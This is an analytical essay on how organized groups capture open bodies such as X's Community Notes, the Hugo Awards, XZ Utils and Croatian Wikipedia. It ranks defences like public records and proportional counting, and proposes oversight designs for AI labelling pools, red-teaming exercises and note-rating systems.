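Requiring opponents to agree weakens oversight of polarizing posts even if nobody manipulates the system. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design*, analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, and compared them with data on political positions in 13 countries. As X intended, the formula identified the main political divide in each country and selected notes with support across it. This left polarizing posts without notes more often than other posts. Notes about the American, British and French elections of 2024 and the German election of 2025 were systematically less likely to appear.

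In 2026 an influencer posted screenshots of an Associated Press results page as it updated, claiming the changing numbers proved that officials were rigging the Los Angeles mayoral count against Spencer Pratt. X's owner, Elon Musk, helped spread the claim. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both humans and AI systems proposed notes. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that none of the notes passed the rating process. Well-sourced corrections were already available, so faster or more numerous AI writers would not have solved the problem.

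More ratings would help only some of the notes marked "Needs More Ratings." Miller and colleagues report that 54% of them have fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% have enough to become Helpful, but their raters haven't reached agreement. Some of these notes are mediocre. R Street explains that others may have dozens of ratings, most of them positive, but support from only one side. X gives all of them the same label, so the public can't tell a note that few people have rated from one that divides people.

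An earlier sample from Poynter (2024) fits this pattern. It covered popular posts about the American election on Election Day 2024 that each had at least one note with more than 100 ratings. Of the 849 notes on these posts, 24 (2.8%) were rated helpful. Many of the posts expressed opinions or predictions, which a note can't really correct, so the low figure does not mean that hundreds of good corrections were never shown.

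The formula can also miss good notes for reasons unrelated to elections. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, it left more than 40% of truly helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. The researchers counted a note as truly helpful if they had assigned it a score above 0.40, a hidden value that real notes don't have. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the formula missed only 1.3%. The simulated notes differed between the tests, but the contrast suggests that sparse ratings explain part of the loss.

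The notes that do appear tend to be good. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. Agreement across political lines may also persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. For this reason, DiResta has supported the idea since 2022 and built an AI that writes notes on election rumours. A lower threshold would let more corrections through but would also make it easier for one side to attach its opinions to the other's posts.

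This makes the most divisive falsehoods the safest for an organized interest to spread. A campaign that spreads one may not need fake accounts to block a note, because its sincere supporters will rate the note unhelpful without being asked. The absence of a note on a political post is therefore poor evidence that the post is accurate.

Chuai and colleagues suggest letting expert fact-checkers take the lead on political and other high-stakes posts, with volunteers handling the rest. Experts could publish a correction that one side rejects, but somebody would have to choose them, and Community Notes was created to avoid that kind of central control. Meta has moved in the opposite direction, replacing its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with notes. The midterms of November 2026 were the first national vote there since the change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community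 Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that Meta's volunteers added notes to politicians' posts but did not always use them to check facts.

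## What the cases share and which defences worked

The nine bodies do very different work, but in each of them outsiders rely on decisions they can't easily check.

| Case | Route | People or accounts | Time until discovery | Who discovered it | What ended it | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office Open XML | Packed committees | Over 20 companies in Sweden | Days, in Sweden | Other members and a leak | Sweden annulled its vote | Disputed |
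| Croatian Wikipedia | Offices | A small group of administrators | Unclear; editors complained for years | Editors | Volunteers removed the group | Proven |
| XZ Utils | One maintainer's trust | One person or a small team | 29 months from the first patch | An engineer, by chance | The maintainer cut off access | Takeover proven, but brief |
| RubyGems | Account access, perhaps money | A board and a few people with access | One day | A removed maintainer | Ruby's core team took over the code | Disputed |
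| Vaccine reports | Influence on who reports | 213 litigation-related reports in 2002 | About four years | Outside researchers | Nothing | Only possible |
| Paid labelling | Accounts | Depends on the pool | No known case | – | – | Only possible |
| Chatbot Arena | Private tests | Up to 27 models from one company | Roughly a year | A competitor's researchers | Nothing | Only possible |
| Public red-teaming | An unreleased report | One agency | Under a year | Journalists | Nothing | Only possible |
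| Community Notes | Coordinated ratings | Five accounts in Britain | Unclear | Journalists | Unclear | Only possible |

Croatian Wikipedia is the only case where an organized interest is known to have kept control for years. Jia Tan's takeover of XZ Utils is also proven, but Tan never controlled the whole project and lost access soon after the discovery. Packing or unequal access is well documented in some of the other cases, but nobody has shown that it led to lasting control.

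A few people or accounts were often enough because few others were taking part. Five accounts matter when a dozen people rate a note, and so does one patient contributor when a project has one tired maintainer. People seem to have noticed sooner when someone lost something visible. Ruby's maintainers lost their access overnight and said so the next day, whereas Tan's early patches did no harm and gave nobody a reason to complain.

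As far as is known, none of these bodies uncovered the problem through its own routine checks. Where a takeover ended, it was because someone still had power that the group lacked. Lasse Collin had kept control of the main XZ website, and Croatian editors could turn to volunteers with authority across all of Wikipedia.

In the four AI-related cases (labelling, Chatbot Arena, red-teaming and Community Notes), the labellers, testers and raters usually can't vote on the rules, whereas members of a wiki or a standards committee can vote on at least some of them. Whoever owns or pays for the AI-related system can therefore influence the result without recruiting anyone, and defences against false members don't prevent this.

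### A voting rule that faced the same opponents twice

To test a defence properly, a body would have to change one rule and then face the same opponents again. None of the nine did this, but the Hugo Awards came close. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, vote on these annual prizes, and anyone can buy a membership. Each member used to nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists to choose a winner.

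In 2015, organizers posted two overlapping lists of nominees on blogs, called Sad Puppies and Rabid Puppies, and asked followers to vote for them. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that works on these slates took all five places first offered in seven of the 17 categories, although slate voters were a minority. Other members voted against the slates in the final round, and "No Award" won five categories, as many as in at least the previous 50 years combined.

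A slate wins because other voters scatter their votes. In an example from Quinn and Schneier, 800 voters spread 2,400 nominations over 20 works, which receive between 80 and 160 each. Another 200 voters all nominate the same five works. Those five get 200 nominations each and take all five places, though just 20% of the voters nominated them.

Quinn helped design a new rule, nicknamed E Pluribus Hugo, after Schneier started a discussion of the problem on a blog. It works in rounds:

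1. Each ballot has one point per category, which it divides equally among the works it names that are still in the running.
2. The administrators find the two works with the fewest points.
3. Of those two, the work that fewer ballots name drops out. Ballots that named it now divide their point among their remaining works.
4. The rounds continue until only the finalists are left.

Suppose ten works remain in the example. Five are slate works with about 200 nominations each, and the others have 160, 150, 140, 130 and 120. Suppose also that each ordinary ballot has only one work left. Each slate work has about 40 points, because the slate's 200 ballots split their points five ways, while the other works have as many points as nominations. The two works with the fewest points are therefore both from the slate, and one of them is eliminated. The remaining slate works rise to 50 points each, then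 67, then 100, but they still have the fewest points, so one is eliminated each round until a single slate work is left with 200 points. The work with 120 is eliminated next. The slate ends up with one of the five finalists, in proportion to its 20% of the voters.

When Quinn and Schneier applied the rule to the actual 2015 ballots, the slates lost one finalist in each of six categories and two in each of two others. The slates still held most of the places in some categories, but every category had at least one finalist from outside them. Quinn and Schneier also added an imaginary, perfectly disciplined bloc to the 2014 ballots to see how large it had to be.

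| Places the bloc reliably wins, out of five | Share of voters needed under the old rule | Share needed under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% |

Quinn and Schneier argue that even a bloc with excellent information about other people's votes could gain at most one place by voting tactically. Their proof is informal and assumes that the bloc shares no favourites with other voters.

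Members first approved the E Pluribus Hugo rule by 186 votes to 62 in 2015, and it took effect in 2017. According to File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022), the Rabid Puppies' organizer placed 61 picks on the 2016 ballot. In 2017 he listed only one work in most categories. Sixteen of his 22 picks had enough support to reach the ballot, and 11 remained after administrators removed ineligible ones.

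This is a large drop, but the new rule may not be the only cause. Members had also increased the number of finalists from five to six. *Booted from the Ballot*, a post on a Hugo administrator's blog, From the Heart of Europe, reports that nominating ballots peaked at 4,032 in 2016, so some slate voters may have lost interest. According to File 770, the organizer himself named the rule as his reason for changing tactics, which is better evidence of the rule's effect than the totals alone.

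The published counts also show the rule working on a small scale. In the World Science Fiction Society's minutes (WSFS, 2022), one of the rule's sponsors describes two nominees that appeared together on 55 ballots. One had six more ballots to itself and the other had 21, so they had 33.5 and 48.5 points while both were in the running. Once the weaker one was eliminated, the other had 76 points, and only that one reached the final ballot.

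The rule can do harm in years without a slate. Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *The Maginot Line of Fandom* (2024) counts 35 changes among almost 900 finalists, about 4%. One change, in 2022, kept a fanzine off the ballot that would have been the first by Black fans to become a finalist. A member at the 2022 meeting warned that the rule could hurt works by minority authors more generally, because their supporters may nominate them alongside more popular books. An experienced administrator objected that the rule doesn't reduce a 20% slate to 20% of the places and that outsiders can't audit it. Members kept the rule anyway and removed its expiry date.

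The blog also says the rule failed in 2023, when Worldcon was in Chengdu, China. But *The 2023 Hugo Awards* (Barkley and Sanford, 2024) reports that leaked emails indicate administrators removed authors and works that year for political reasons. From the Heart of Europe describes even the published number of ballots as unreliable. Results like these can't be used to judge whether the counting rule works, but the case shows that such a rule offers no protection against the people who count the ballots.

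### Ranking the defences

Nobody has tested the main defences against each other. The order below is a judgement that gives more weight to evidence than to cost.

| Rank | Defence | Best evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public records | Exposed rating campaigns on X and the 2023 Hugo exclusions | Privacy | Misses private deals and falsified records |
| 2 | Appeal to an outside body | Ended the Croatian takeover | Needs informed people with real power | Acts too late, or has its own interests |
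| 3 | Proportional counting | Hugo ballots before and after the change | Harder to explain | Large blocs still win places |
| 4 | Random assignment | Simple arithmetic; X uses a version | Participants can't choose their work | Small pools, or many accounts per person |
| 5 | Bridging | Daily use on X | Leaves good notes unpublished | Divisive subjects; organized groups |
| 6 | Closing the electorate | Rules on Serbian and English Wikipedia | Keeps out honest latecomers | Patient groups |
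| 7 | Two-person approval | Reasoning from XZ Utils | A second volunteer | The second person is an accomplice |
| 8 | Open access to office, with fixed terms | One pair of Wikipedia editions, for openness only | Loss of experience | The same people win again |
| 9 | Independent funding | The RubyGems dispute | Money that is hard to find | Donors who all want the same thing |
| 10 | Identity checks | Some obvious fakes caught | Privacy and exclusion | Real people who sell their votes or accounts |

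Public records rank first because they let people outside the body find problems that its officers missed or caused. The Hugos release detailed voting data after the ceremony, and LAist reports that the 2023 figures raised suspicion because well-known authors were missing. The official figures listed 12 disqualified nominees. From the Heart of Europe says that administrators probably removed votes for many more Chinese nominees at an earlier stage, leaving over 20 disqualifications out of the figures. A record is much less useful when only the people under suspicion keep it.

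In that case, the missing evidence came from an administrator who released emails and files. Insiders or leaks also exposed Microsoft's offer to Swedish companies and the paid editing of Wikipedia from London. Protecting people who speak up is therefore a sensible and probably inexpensive addition to public records. LAcon V's *2026 WSFS Business Meeting Agenda* (2026) included proposals for a whistleblower policy and an interim ombuds office, but it is too early to know whether either would expose more problems.

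An outside body needs the power to act and enough knowledge to judge the dispute, and it must act in time. In 2025, two years after the Chengdu awards, the society set up a trial committee to examine the conduct of some of the people involved. The society's Mark Protection Committee (2024) had already proposed a faster safeguard, in which members would elect two people with staggered terms to monitor each year's Hugo administration from the inside.

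Random assignment, proportional counting and bridging all limit how much a group can gain by having many members, but they suit different tasks. Random assignment needs many small items, proportional counting needs several winners, and bridging needs a voting history that shows who usually disagrees. None of them would have helped with the single board vote that decided who controlled RubyGems.

Closing the voter roll before a contested vote is easy and would have kept the late arrivals in Sweden from voting. It ranks lower because a group that plans ahead can join before the deadline. Tan did something similar by working for more than a year before asking anything of XZ's users. A body can also tell all its members when an unusual number of people join, so that those who don't usually vote know they are needed.

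The evidence for the next three defences is thin. Kharazian and colleagues link Serbian Wikipedia's resistance to capture to the early openness of its offices, but their comparison doesn't test fixed terms. A term limit does spare volunteers from having to remove a colleague, which they tend to find unpleasant. Savings are more useful than a cap on each donor's share of funding. A year's reserve would have made it easier for Ruby Central's directors to refuse a donor's condition.

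Identity checks come last, although checking who had voted worked once at the Hugos. In 2024 the organizers, Glasgow 2024 (2024), disqualified 377 of the 3,813 final votes, or 9.9%. Some of the voters' names were translations of consecutive numbers. Many of the disqualified votes favoured one finalist, who did not win after those votes were removed. But the organizers also received a confidential report that somebody had refunded the membership fees of people who voted as instructed, and those people could have passed any identity check. The organizers removed only votes they could show did not come from real people, so votes bought from real people may have stayed in the count.

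### When defences conflict

Identity checks can endanger the people they are meant to protect. A Wikipedia editor in a country that blocks the site has good reason not to show anyone their passport. As a compromise, a separate organization could confirm that each account belongs to a different person and give the oversight body only a pseudonym. No case here has tested this, and it works only if participants trust the organization that holds their names. It also wouldn't stop people from renting out their accounts, which labellers already do.

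Publishing data helps attackers as well as researchers. Selvam and colleagues could test X's rating system because its code and ratings were public, but anyone planning a campaign could do the same. X's 48-hour delay makes the data less useful for influencing a current note. A body could also publish its rules and results but keep secret exactly how much suspicious agreement triggers an investigation, though members then couldn't tell whether the operator applies that threshold fairly.

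Glasgow 2024 had to keep its raw votes private because of ballot secrecy and data protection law, and it had no system of independent audit, so voters had to trust the organizers about the 377 disqualifications. An auditor who could see everything but publish only conclusions would have helped. Gray Swan already shares its red-teaming data with two government institutes in a similar way.

Rules that keep newcomers from voting can also protect the people already in charge. Croatian Wikipedia's problem was a closed leadership, and a long waiting period could have helped that group keep control. A short wait that applies equally to everyone, followed by full rights to vote and stand for office, avoids most of this risk. Serbian Wikipedia's three-month rule for voters is a reasonable model.

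### Signs to watch for in any open body

Bodies with votes and offices can measure several warning signs from records they already keep:

- the number of people who joined since the last vote, compared with the usual turnout
- the time since anyone new gained an important office
- the share of bans and removals that a small group carried out, and how many of the people affected had criticized that group
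- the number of months the body could operate without its largest funder

None of these signs proves capture, because a popular project attracts newcomers and a small one may go years without needing another administrator. But if there is a sudden change, someone outside the leadership should look more closely.

### Three designs for AI oversight

The three designs below combine defences that other bodies have used. Nobody has tested any of them as a whole, and "proposal" marks the parts that go beyond the documented cases.

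| | Labelling pool | Public red-teaming exercise | Note-rating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | People who pass a skills test; a separate firm checks for duplicates (proposal) | Anyone, with invited specialists for restricted models | Anyone with a verified phone number, after a short wait (proposal) |
| Who assigns the work | A computer, at random | Participants choose half; a computer assigns half (proposal) | Raters choose freely, but only ratings the system requested decide a note's status (proposal) |
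| Who can overrule | A second random group rechecks disputed items (proposal) | Two graders from different organizations, with a third if they disagree (proposal) | A random panel reviews notes that lose their status after a surge of ratings (proposal) |
| Who pays | The buyer, at a rate that doesn't depend on the answers | Several developers, in full before testing begins (proposal) | The platform, which also funds an outside auditor for a fixed term (proposal) |
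| What is published | Size of the pool, rejection rates and levels of agreement (proposal) | Tasks, sponsors and publication date in advance; later, failures by model and sponsors' comments (proposal) | Code, delayed ratings and the operator of every AI writer (proposal for the operators) |

#### A labelling pool

Random assignment keeps colluding labellers apart, but it also makes them harder to find, because two accounts that rarely label the same item leave little evidence that they agree unusually often. The company could solve this by giving every labeller the same 40 disputed questions, mixed into their ordinary work over several months. The questions would have no correct answers and would be used to show which people answer alike.

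Suppose two honest labellers have a 50% chance of agreeing on each of the 40 questions. The chance that they agree on at least 34 is about 1 in 240,000. But a pool of 400 labellers contains 79,800 pairs, so in more than a quarter of such pools, at least one honest pair would agree that often by luck. This would happen more often among people with similar opinions. The company should therefore test a suspicious pair on new questions before it accuses anyone, and look for clusters of accounts as well as pairs.

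The company should also compare recent recruits with established labellers on each subject, in case the newcomers differ on only one political topic. A real difference of opinion could produce that pattern too, for example after it starts recruiting in another country, so the company should check whether the newcomers arrived through one recruiter, share payment details or work from the same place.

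#### A public red-teaming exercise

Assigning some tasks would bring more attention to the subjects that participants neglected at DEF CON in 2023. If organizers had assigned half of the conversations evenly across the 21 tasks, each task would have had at least 415 conversations, instead of as few as 191. Some participants might leave if they couldn't always choose their tasks, so organizers should try this at a small event first.

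Developers would pay before testing starts so none could withhold money over a bad result. The contract would let the organizers publish on the announced date without a sponsor's approval. A government agency that joined would accept the same terms, which would prevent a repeat of the unreleased NIST report or at least make the agency refuse in public.

The earliest sign of capture might be a change to the task list after sponsors have seen it. Organizers can make such changes visible by keeping every draft and publishing the reason for each removal. They should also record how often graders reject reports about each sponsor's model. A high rejection rate may only mean that the reports about that model are weak, so graders from another organization should recheck a random sample without knowing which model produced the answers. Other signs are a missed publication date and a sudden increase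 in worthless submissions.

#### A note-rating system

X already uses the ratings it requests as a check before it shows a note. This design would let those ratings alone decide when a note appears and when it disappears. Volunteers could still rate whatever they liked, and the system could use their ratings to decide which notes need attention. An organized group that rushed to rate one note would then have little direct effect. Decisions would be slower, since the system would have to wait for enough of the people it asked to respond. That delay could be serious when a rumour is spreading fast, and the operator should measure it before adopting the rule fully.

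The system would keep bridging but label notes with few ratings differently from notes that divide raters. Readers still wouldn't get a correction on the most divisive posts, but they would at least learn that someone has written one and that people disagree about it.

A growing gap between requested and volunteered ratings is the most direct sign of an organized campaign. The auditor should check whether the gap appears mainly on notes about one party, company or country, and track the number of active human raters.

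The auditor should watch the platform as closely as it watches the crowd. Each month it should report what share of visible notes comes from the largest single operator, counting the platform's own AI as an operator, and whether requests for ratings favour that operator's notes.
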